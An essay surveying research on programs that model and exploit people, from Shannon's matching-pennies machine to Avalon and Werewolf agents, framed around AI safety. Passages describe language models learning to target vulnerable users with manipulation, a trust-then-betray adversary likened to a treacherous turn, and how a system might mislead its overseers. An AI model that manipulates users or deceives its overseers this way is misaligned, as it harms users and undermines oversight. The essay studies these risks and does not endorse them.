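In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. At Bell Labs, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine out of relays (electrical switches) to play this game against people. Hagelbarger's *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) presents his machine as a step toward computers that adapt to a changing environment, which telephone companies could use to serve customers with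 changing needs.

*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how both machines worked. Hagelbarger's machine recorded whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it had won the last round. For each of the eight possible combinations, it kept a counter between −3 and +3, which went up when repeating its choice would have won and down when switching would have won. It also recorded its results from the last two times it was in that situation. After two wins it followed the counter, after one win it followed the counter with odds of three to one, and after two losses it chose at random. This fallback was a simple form of safe exploitation, because an opponent who learned to predict the machine would push it back toward equilibrium play.

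Shannon's machine needed only about half as many relays. It distinguished eight situations, described in terms of the human player, such as "the player wins, plays differently, and loses" (from a memo quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953*, 2023). For each situation, the machine stored whether the player had repeated or switched the last two times it came up. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that the player would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. This took 16 bits of memory, two for each situation.

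Suppose that in one of these situations a player switches with probability q, independently each time. The machine then wins with probability

q³ + (1 − q)³ + q(1 − q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q).

The first two terms cover the cases where the player does the same thing three times in a row, and the third covers those where the machine guesses correctly at random. Against a player who switches 70 percent of the time, the machine wins 58 percent of those rounds, whereas a best response would win 70 percent. Against a player who switches 60 percent of the time, it wins only 52 percent. So 16 bits are enough to exploit strong habits, but the machine gains little from weak ones.

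Neither machine started with any information about its opponent, but the designers assumed that a player's next choice depends on whether they have just won and whether they have just switched. Shannon wrote, in a passage quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, that his machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's method than to von Neumann's. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a player wins this game by reading his opponents.

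The method also works against machines. The two inventors' machines played several thousand games against each other, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software, Shannon's won an average of 55.8 rounds out of 100. After 50 rounds it led by only 26.9 to 23.1, probably because neither machine yet had enough data on the other to predict it well.

A book reviewer wrote in the South China Morning Post that Shannon's machine "beat all comers", but this phrase is not a count of wins and losses. Breazu and colleagues also tried a program with a longer memory on a few people. It usually won, but the results varied so much from person to person that the team did not publish the scores.

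A newer program for the same game starts with a model of human reasoning, whereas Shannon's machine started with eight empty boxes. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) combines the theory that people reason a limited number of steps ahead with Bayesian updating during play.

### How long the habits are

Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors program works much like Shannon's machine, but it keeps several tables, or predictors, with different memory lengths and follows whichever has done best recently. Of the 52 students who played it, 41 faced a version with five predictors and 11 faced one with ten.

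All the students knew they were playing against a program, and they earned money for winning. The program beat over 95 percent of them, which is at least 50 students. The most predictable student lost 198 rounds, drew 55 and won 47. However, the program was less uniformly successful than the share of students beaten suggests. Over 300 rounds, luck alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 14 points. Three of the 11 students who faced the ten-predictor version lost by ten points or fewer, so the program may have found nothing to exploit in them.

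For those 11 students, Wang and colleagues also calculated what each predictor would have scored by itself:

| Rounds remembered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All ten predictors combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25 | 40 | 45 | 48 | 38 | 33 | 36 |

The students' moves evidently depended on more than the last round, but not on many more. A memory of four rounds distinguishes 81 sequences, each of which comes up fewer than four times on average in 300 rounds. The predictor could hardly have done so well on so few observations unless the students kept repeating a few sequences. The combined program scored less than the best single predictor, so switching between predictors may not have helped with this group. The comparison is imperfect because the students were reacting to the combined program's moves and might have played differently against another program.

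### Loki and Poki

In the late 1990s, researchers at the University of Alberta built Loki, a program that played Texas hold'em with people on an internet server. *Opponent Modeling in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) describes how Loki observed its opponents, built models of them and adapted its play. The trade magazine Card Player reports that Loki ranked in the top 5 percent on its server at tables with several players. It lost badly to a live expert in a two-player match. If the expert raised with a seven and a two, a terrible hand, Loki couldn't tell whether this was a mistake or a deliberate attempt to confuse it later.

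It is hard to tell how much of Loki's success came from learning about people. Very early versions roughly broke even in about 12,000 hands, and a later version with opponent modeling seemed much stronger in 8,894 hands. But the results depended heavily on who was playing, and the later version applied one general model to all opponents, so it was not exploiting individuals' habits.

The group later replaced Loki with a program called Poki. In *Improved Opponent Modeling in Poker* (2000), Davidson, Billings and colleagues called an accurate understanding of each opponent's style essential to success. DeepStack and Libratus later beat professionals without modeling their styles. Modeling may have seemed essential at the time because no program could yet play close to equilibrium, so programs had to exploit their opponents' mistakes to make up for their own.

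### Practicing on a network that imitates people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, started from human data and looked for weaknesses afterward. They used the same procedure in three tasks:

1. They took records of people doing the task under ordinary conditions and trained a small network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier ones. For the first task they used data that an earlier study had published, and for the other two they collected their own.
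2. They froze this network and used it as a stand-in for a person. A second program, the adversary, practiced on it by reinforcement learning. The adversary controlled part of what the simulated person saw or earned, and received a reward when the simulated person did what it wanted.
3. They tested the adversary on new participants, recruited online.

The first step was necessary because training the adversary required far more interaction than people could provide. In the simplest task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained their candidate adversaries for up to 900,000 iterations. They write that training directly on people would be unfeasible.

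| Task | People whose choices trained the network | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the adversary's preferred square 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key for one shape but not for another | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investing money with a partner | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random |

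#### Two squares

In the first task, participants chose between a left and a right square 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The adversary's goal was to get people to favor a particular square. Before each choice, it decided which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

The adversary did so mainly by hiding the other square's rewards. If a person is about to choose left, a reward on the right counts toward the quota of 25, but the person never sees it. In simulations, the adversary started with a run of rewards on the left, then thinned them out once the player settled there, while it used up the rewards on the right. Some simulated players tended to try the right square once and return to the left if they got no reward, so the adversary put a reward on the right just after they left it.

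Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary without human data, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to directly testing generic skill. This adversary practiced on a model of 1,000 artificial players that used Q-learning, a standard method in which a player estimates each square's value and updates the estimate after every result. The researchers then tested each adversary on both kinds of simulated player. An adversary with no influence would score 50 percent.

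| Adversary trained on | Against the network that imitates people | Against artificial players |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Artificial players | 58.1% | 73.4% |

The adversary trained on artificial players had a little under a third of the influence of the one trained on human data (8.1 points above 50, compared with 26.4). Learning to steer one kind of learner therefore partly carried over, but most of the effect depended on how people in particular respond to rewards. Both figures in the middle column come from simulations, and real participants (70 percent) were somewhat harder to steer than the network. The artificial players were also all of one type, and an adversary trained on many types of learner, as programs were with varied partners in Overcooked, might have done better with people.

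#### Errors and trust

In the second task, participants saw 350 shapes one after another. They had to press a key for the common shape but not for the rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could only choose the order. It put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people tend to make mistakes, but kept them spread out so that people would not become alert. This raised errors by nearly a quarter. The adversary set the order without observing the participant. It relied only on knowledge of people in general, so a ban on learning from individuals would have made no difference.

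The third task is a ten-round investment game. In each round, the participant receives 20 units and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues first had people play with a partner that repaid random fractions. Participants usually invested more after a large repayment. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible learned to repay generously at first, returning up to 75 percent of very small investments. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

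They trained another adversary in the same way to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It also built trust early, then often returned around 30 percent of the tripled amount, which leaves both players with about 20 units when the participant invests 10. With 155 new participants, it produced a smaller gap in earnings than random repayment did. The developers therefore only had to change the reward to get both a selfish strategy and a fair one from the same model of people. This is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared about systems that model people.

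But the comparison with random repayment is a weak test of how much the human data helped. A partner that repays at random gives back about half of what it receives. A fixed rule of returning a quarter could probably earn more without using any data, and the experiment did not test one.

### Influence pieced together from recordings

Dezfouli and colleagues mention an alternative that doesn't need a simulated person. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything out during training. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to Overcooked, using recordings of people playing with each other. They wanted a program to steer weak partners toward better play.

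Recordings rarely show one player skillfully influencing another, so the program has to assemble the strategy from pieces of different games. Suppose that in one game a player sets a plate on a counter for no particular reason, and in another a player notices a plate nearby, picks it up and serves the soup. Offline reinforcement learning can assign a high value to having a plate near the partner, because the partner then tends to serve soup, and so a high value to putting one there. The program can thus learn to place a plate so that its partner will serve the soup, even if no recording shows a player doing this. Hong and colleagues hypothesized that this could work even with data containing no evidence of influence. They also wanted the program to affect a partner's underlying strategy over a longer period, not just the next move.

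This program gets all its knowledge of people from the recordings, so a restricted system could not copy its method. The method is more of a problem for a weaker restriction that removes only examples of persuasion and manipulation from the training data. If a program can learn to influence people from examples of ordinary behavior, most of what it needs would remain in the data.

### Approval from simulated users

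In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

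A program can win more approval by manipulating only vulnerable users, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable, and honest answers win approval from half of all users. Manipulative answers win approval from 90 percent of vulnerable users but only 20 percent of the others. Manipulating everyone would lower the approval rate from 50 percent to about 21 percent, while manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it to 50.8 percent. An increase that small would be hard to notice. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find two with vulnerable users on average, and would have about a 13 percent chance of finding none.

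This result provides little evidence about restricted systems. Language models learn from human text before such training begins, so they may already have known which appeals work on which people. A system without that knowledge would have to learn this from approvals alone. The users were also simulated, so a model could have learned ways to please them that would not work on real people.

### Beyond repeated choices

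The programs that began without human data succeeded in games that repeat a few choices many times and reveal the result of each one immediately. Shannon's machine can fill its table in a few dozen rounds because each of its situations comes up about once every eight rounds. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the table, so ten more would bring it to 8,192 entries. Situations in a negotiation or an audit almost never recur exactly, so a program can't rely on a table and has to generalize from one situation to another.

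People can be influenced in less repetitive settings too, but in these studies the influence came from a model of people. Researchers have fitted a model of how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then used it to alter the explanations. People's decisions moved toward the targets the researchers had chosen, and many participants noticed nothing odd. *Position* (2025) argues that anyone testing the robustness of AI-assisted decisions must account for such human factors. It adds a timing attack that exploits the fact that people act in sequence. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI that persuaded people better than elite debaters did had learned from vast amounts of human text.

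The investment game is the most worrying case for restricted systems, because its adversary behaved well until it had more to gain by behaving badly. This is a small version of the treacherous turn, which Shah thought would require a model of the overseers. The adversary probably would not have learned this strategy through self-play. As in the centipede game, reasoning back from the last round leads to an equilibrium in which nobody invests, and programs that reached it would have no chance to learn that people reward generosity with trust.

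However, the network that simulated people learned from only 2,320 investments by 232 participants. Dezfouli and colleagues collected this data with a partner that repaid at random, much as an untrained program would when it first explores. The adversary needed human data first, but a deployed system could gather that data itself from a few hundred people, then train a network on it and practice against that network between sessions.

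So few decisions were enough partly because the game is small. The adversary had five possible repayments and ten rounds, and the next investment showed the effect of each repayment. An auditor reviewing a transit design can object to far more than five things and may take weeks to respond, so a system would need many more encounters to learn what an auditor will accept.

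## Hidden-role games with human players

In a hidden-role game, a small group whose members know one another hides among a larger group whose members know only their own roles. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, the werewolves secretly choose a victim each night. By day, the surviving players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win by eliminating every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number. The minority has to seem cooperative while it works against the group, which makes these games closer to a treacherous turn than poker or Stratego are.

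The Resistance: Avalon eliminates no players and produces more solid evidence. In a five-player game, three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. Players take turns proposing a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If a majority approves, each team member secretly chooses success or failure. Resistance members must choose success, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. The Resistance needs three successful missions. The spies win if three missions fail or the group rejects five proposals in a row. One Resistance member, Merlin, knows who the spies are but must hide this knowledge. If the Resistance completes three missions, the spies can still win if one of them, the Assassin, correctly names Merlin.

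### What logic alone reveals

Two spies among five players could be any of 10 pairs. Suppose Ann and Bob go on the first mission and it fails. At least one of them is a spy, so an outside observer can rule out the three pairs formed by the other players, Carla, Dan and Eve. Seven pairs remain, and Ann and Bob each belong to four of them. If all seven are equally likely, the probability of being a spy has risen from 4/10 to 4/7 for Ann and Bob, and fallen to 2/7 for each of the others.

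The players can do better because they know their own roles. If Carla is in the Resistance, she can also drop the pairs that include her, leaving five, three of which include Ann. If Ann is in the Resistance, she knows that Bob is a spy, but Bob will accuse her just as confidently.

If Carla and Dan then go on the second mission and it fails too, each mission must have included exactly one spy, so Eve is innocent. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle to two of the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons step by step, and both failed to clear Eve. The sample answer in the paper gives every player a 50 percent chance of being a spy, which adds up to 2.5 spies when there are only two. Larger models solved the puzzle.

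Players can deduce little from a successful mission, because a spy may choose success to gain trust. The 4/7 figure also depends on an assumption about how spies behave. The game reveals how many team members chose failure, but not which ones. If only one did, and spies always choose failure, then Ann and Bob can't both be spies, which leaves six possible pairs and lowers Ann's probability of being a spy to 1/2. If spies sometimes leave the sabotage to a partner, Ann and Bob could still both be spies.

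### What a vote means

Any player may vote either way on a proposal, so votes rule nothing out. They are evidence only to someone with a model of how spies and Resistance members vote. Suppose Eve voted against sending Ann and Bob, and that Resistance members reject such a team 40 percent of the time. If spies want a spy on the mission and reject the team only 20 percent of the time, Eve's vote lowers the probability that she is a spy from 2/7 to 1/6. But if spies reject it 80 percent of the time to look innocent later, the same vote raises the probability to 4/9.

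A program can get these percentages from records of human games, from its designers or from self-play. In *CSP4SDG*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025) relied on designers. Their software discards every role assignment that contradicts the events of a game, then favors those that fit softer assumptions, such as that people approve teams whose members they trust. They tested it on 12,699 archived Avalon games, with records of votes and missions but no conversation. The scores below are the average probability that the software gave to each player's exact role.

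| Games and viewpoint | Logic only | With votes and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Six players, outside observer | 0.290 | 0.326 |
| Nine players, outside observer | 0.302 | 0.360 |
| Nine players, Percival | 0.568 | 0.525 |

A player with the Resistance role Percival knows that one of two particular players is Merlin. The cues made predictions from Percival's viewpoint worse in nine-player games, so a crude model of voters can be worse than none. The software only analyzed finished games.

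### DeepRole and silent play

A program that learns to read votes through self-play might be misled by people who vote differently. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, tested this with DeepRole, which trained on five-player Avalon without any human games. There are 60 ways to assign the roles, because each of the 10 pairs of spies allows two choices of Assassin and three of Merlin. DeepRole keeps a probability for each assignment and updates it during the game:

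1. It starts with all 60 assignments equally likely.
2. After each public event, it takes every assignment in turn and asks how likely its own strategy would have been to make each player's choices, given what that player would have known in that role. It multiplies the assignment's probability by the results.
3. It sets the probability of every impossible assignment to zero. Step 2 can't do this because it considers each player separately. If Ann and Bob were both in the Resistance, each would have chosen success, so neither one's behavior looks strange by itself, but the mission could not have failed. Ruling this out leaves 42 of the 60 assignments.
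4. It runs regret minimization over the possible continuations, for all five players in every role they might have, and makes its own choice from the resulting strategy.

Searching to the end of the game would take too long, so DeepRole stops at the next proposal and uses a neural network to estimate the Resistance's chances of winning from there under each role assignment. It has 45 such networks, one for each combination of successful missions, failed missions and rejected proposals. Serrino and colleagues trained them in reverse order, starting with random situations near the end of the game. They solved those situations, trained networks on the solutions, and used those networks to solve earlier situations.

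DeepRole therefore assumes that Eve votes as DeepRole would in her place. Regret minimization also guarantees nothing in a five-player game, so theory gave little reason to expect the program to do well among people.

Serrino and colleagues put DeepRole on ProAvalon.com, a website where people play Avalon, and collected 2,189 games that included both people and programs. The people knew which players were programs. They could chat, but DeepRole neither sent nor read messages. The table compares the fifth player's win rate when that player was DeepRole and when it was a person, with standard errors.

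| Other four players | Fifth player's side | DeepRole as fifth | Person as fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | Either | 46.9% ± 0.6 | 38.8% ± 1.3 |
| DeepRole | Resistance | 34.4% ± 0.7 | 25.6% ± 1.5 |
| DeepRole | Spies | 65.6% ± 0.9 | 57.8% ± 2.0 |
| People | Either | 60.0% ± 5.5 | 48.1% ± 1.2 |
| People | Resistance | 51.4% ± 8.2 | 40.3% ± 1.5 |
| People | Spies | 67.4% ± 7.1 | 59.7% ± 1.9 |

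A person playing with four DeepRoles won about eight percentage points less often than a fifth DeepRole did, a gap too large to be luck over 1,451 such games. The disadvantage was much smaller than in Diplomacy, where a lone program with human-like habits scored almost nothing among six DORAs. DeepRole evidently relies less on private conventions, perhaps because votes and missions leave less room for them than Diplomacy's orders do.

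The evidence that DeepRole does better than a person would when playing with four humans is weaker, because it comes from only 80 games. DeepRole was also a spy in 43 of them, when 32 would be expected, and spies win more often. Weighting the two sides by their expected frequency lowers its win rate from 60 to about 58 percent. This is still ten points above the human figure, but the standard error of the difference is nearly six points. DeepRole was probably at least as good as the average player on the site, but Serrino and colleagues had no way to measure how skilled those players were.

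DeepRole did not use the chat, which may have helped it in some games and hurt it in others. Spies could not mislead it through chat, but it also could not benefit from other players' sound accusations. The human players may have treated DeepRole differently from a human stranger because they knew it was a program.

DeepRole's probabilities give some indication of how well it read people. When it played for the Resistance with four people, it quickly became confident about who the spies were in games where three missions succeeded, but often had not identified them in games where three missions failed. Its estimates also improved during all-human games that it only observed. However, Serrino and colleagues did not compare these estimates with what logic alone would have given, so we don't know how much DeepRole learned from the votes.

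Two games that human players posted online show how DeepRole handles Merlin. In one, a human Merlin repeatedly proposed teams without spies. The missions succeeded, but the proposals gave away the player's knowledge, and DeepRole, playing the Assassin, named them as Merlin. In the other, DeepRole played Merlin and voted against teams without spies, so it seemed to know no more than anyone else. This exasperated a human teammate.

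The spy results matter most for restricted systems. A spy may support the group for several missions before sabotaging one, and DeepRole seems to have done this at least about as well as people do. Shah argued that a treacherous turn requires a model of the overseers. DeepRole's only model of the other players was its own strategy, so generic opponent modeling was enough in this small setting. But apart from the chat, Avalon's rules fix what the group can observe, and DeepRole could practice against copies that observed the same things. The overseers of a real system can choose what to inspect, and a system that knew nothing about them could not practice for that.

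### Learning to talk in *Among Us*

Conversation is a large part of these games when people play them, and a program can't discover English by playing with copies of itself. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to discuss suspects without showing them any human games. They used a version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates carry out tasks in a set of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject.

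Their method rewards listening and speaking separately. Between messages, the software asks each crewmate who the imposter is, and training raises the probability that the crewmate gives to the right answer. A speaker's reward is the change in the sum of the crewmates' probabilities for the true imposter. If three crewmates gave the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 after it, the speaker earns 0.5. Crewmates trained this way won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on tasks and game results. They learned to accuse suspects and cite evidence, some of which they made up.

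Although the crewmates learned without human demonstrations, their training still relied on human data. Each began as RWKV, a language model trained on human text, and a penalty kept it close to that model. The penalty works like human regularization in Diplomacy, but it uses a general model of human writing instead of a record of human games. When Sarkar and colleagues set the penalty too low, the discussions turned into random strings within a few rounds of training.

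The programs sometimes developed private conventions even though they communicated in English. In some runs, all the crewmates learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which was always the imposter. They won nearly every game this way at first, but the strategy would fail if the imposter knew the convention or a crewmate didn't. The researchers prevented it by including one crewmate whose strategy never changed. They tested the finished programs only with other programs, so we don't know whether people would find their arguments convincing.

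### Talking programs that met people

Rahimirad and colleagues tested their Avalon program, GRAIL, with people. GRAIL uses a language model for conversation and a separate probability model to work out the roles. Part of the probability model is a neural network that uses the teams, votes and mission results so far to estimate how likely a player is to be evil. The researchers trained the network on more than 100,000 recorded games but found that 2,500 to 5,000 were enough. GRAIL also uses the language model to judge whether the chat makes each player look more or less suspicious, and adjusts its estimates accordingly. It approves a team only if it estimates that every member is more likely to be good than evil.

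The study used six-player games without Merlin. In each, two people played the evil side against one person and three copies of a program, and nobody told the participants that programs were involved. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025 (reported p = 0.054). The human players were novices, and no game had an all-human good side, so the win rate can't show whether GRAIL was a better teammate than a person. But GRAIL's votes separated good teams from bad ones more accurately than the human players' votes, and participants rated its suggestions as more helpful than those of human teammates.

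GRAIL was less certain about people's roles than about those of other programs, and the chat affected its estimates more when people were playing. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deception than the language models they tested. A program trained only against deceptive programs might therefore be overconfident when it plays against people who lie.

*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a Werewolf program that also uses video and audio of human players. One model transcribes what a player says on camera and describes their expressions and gestures. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reasons about roles and writes a reply, which an animated face speaks. The researchers fine-tuned the language model on 3,000 speaking turns from games between programs, rewarding it for identifying roles correctly and penalizing it for citing irrelevant evidence. To detect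 such evidence, another model deleted each cited observation from the game record and checked whether the conclusion changed.

Sixteen volunteers each played five games, with one person and four programs in every game. CaM-Wolf won 46.8 percent of its games and the people won 45.2 percent of theirs, a difference far too small to be meaningful in a study of this size. The people voted against CaM-Wolf in only about one game in 20, compared with nearly nine in 10 for the program they voted against most. These figures combine CaM-Wolf's games as a villager and as a werewolf, so they don't show how well it deceived people as a werewolf.

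### Tests among programs only

The largest gains come from studies without human players. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained several small language models on hidden-role games. Rewarding them only for winning was unreliable. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. A win depends on so many players and messages that it gives little evidence of which of a program's choices were good. The exception was the Assassin in Avalon, whose success often depends on just identifying Merlin. A model that always played this role improved steadily and learned to say very little until the final guess.

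Rewarding correct inferences worked better. One model's accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 percent at telling good players from evil ones in Avalon, and from 46 to 65 percent at finding the werewolves in Werewolf. The Avalon starting point was low, since calling everyone good in a five-player game would score 60 percent. The researchers also rewarded models for influencing how other players voted. All five models became better at drawing votes toward an innocent player of their choice, though some improved only slightly.

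They then combined both kinds of reward and trained a model to play every member of the good side in nine-player Werewolf. It won between 72 and 96 percent of its games against nine language models playing the werewolves. In blinded ratings of complete games, invited evaluators gave the trained model 2.5 points out of 5 overall and the original model 1.4. One of the study's checks treats another language model as an evaluator, so some of the ratings may not have come from people. Even if they all did, judging a transcript is much easier than playing against someone who is trying to fool you.

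Even when only programs play, a win rate can be hard to interpret. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a running estimate of who the werewolves were. In 200 matched pairs of games, this raised the good side's win rate from 20.5 to 39 percent. But the models' actions agreed with the estimates only about a fifth of the time, and the good side benefited more when only the werewolves received the estimates than when only the good side did. Gao and colleagues leave the cause unresolved.

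### Votes and language

DeepRole trained without human games or human text, so its games with people are evidence that skill from self-play can carry over to human players. The talking programs can't provide such evidence because they all began with a language model, which had already learned a great deal from human text about how people accuse, reassure and lie. Even when all their later training games were between programs, their successes with people can't show how much of their skill came from that text.

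This makes language a problem for a restricted system. In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, the system presents its designs with arguments that its developers find sensible. If it writes those arguments in fluent English, it has probably learned from human text, which contains much of the knowledge about people that its developers meant to withhold. A system that produced only a map and a timetable would be closer to DeepRole. It could still mislead its developers through its choices, as a spy does with votes, but it could not talk them out of their suspicions.

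The value of human data for reading votes is easier to measure. Researchers could show the same recorded games to two programs, one that models voters from self-play, as DeepRole does, and one that models them from human records, as GRAIL does, and compare how soon each identified the spies. They would have to retrain one of the programs, because DeepRole plays a five-player game with Merlin, while GRAIL plays a six-player game without him. None of these studies made the comparison, and Xu and colleagues left DeepRole out of their study because it was built to win games, not to report roles each round.
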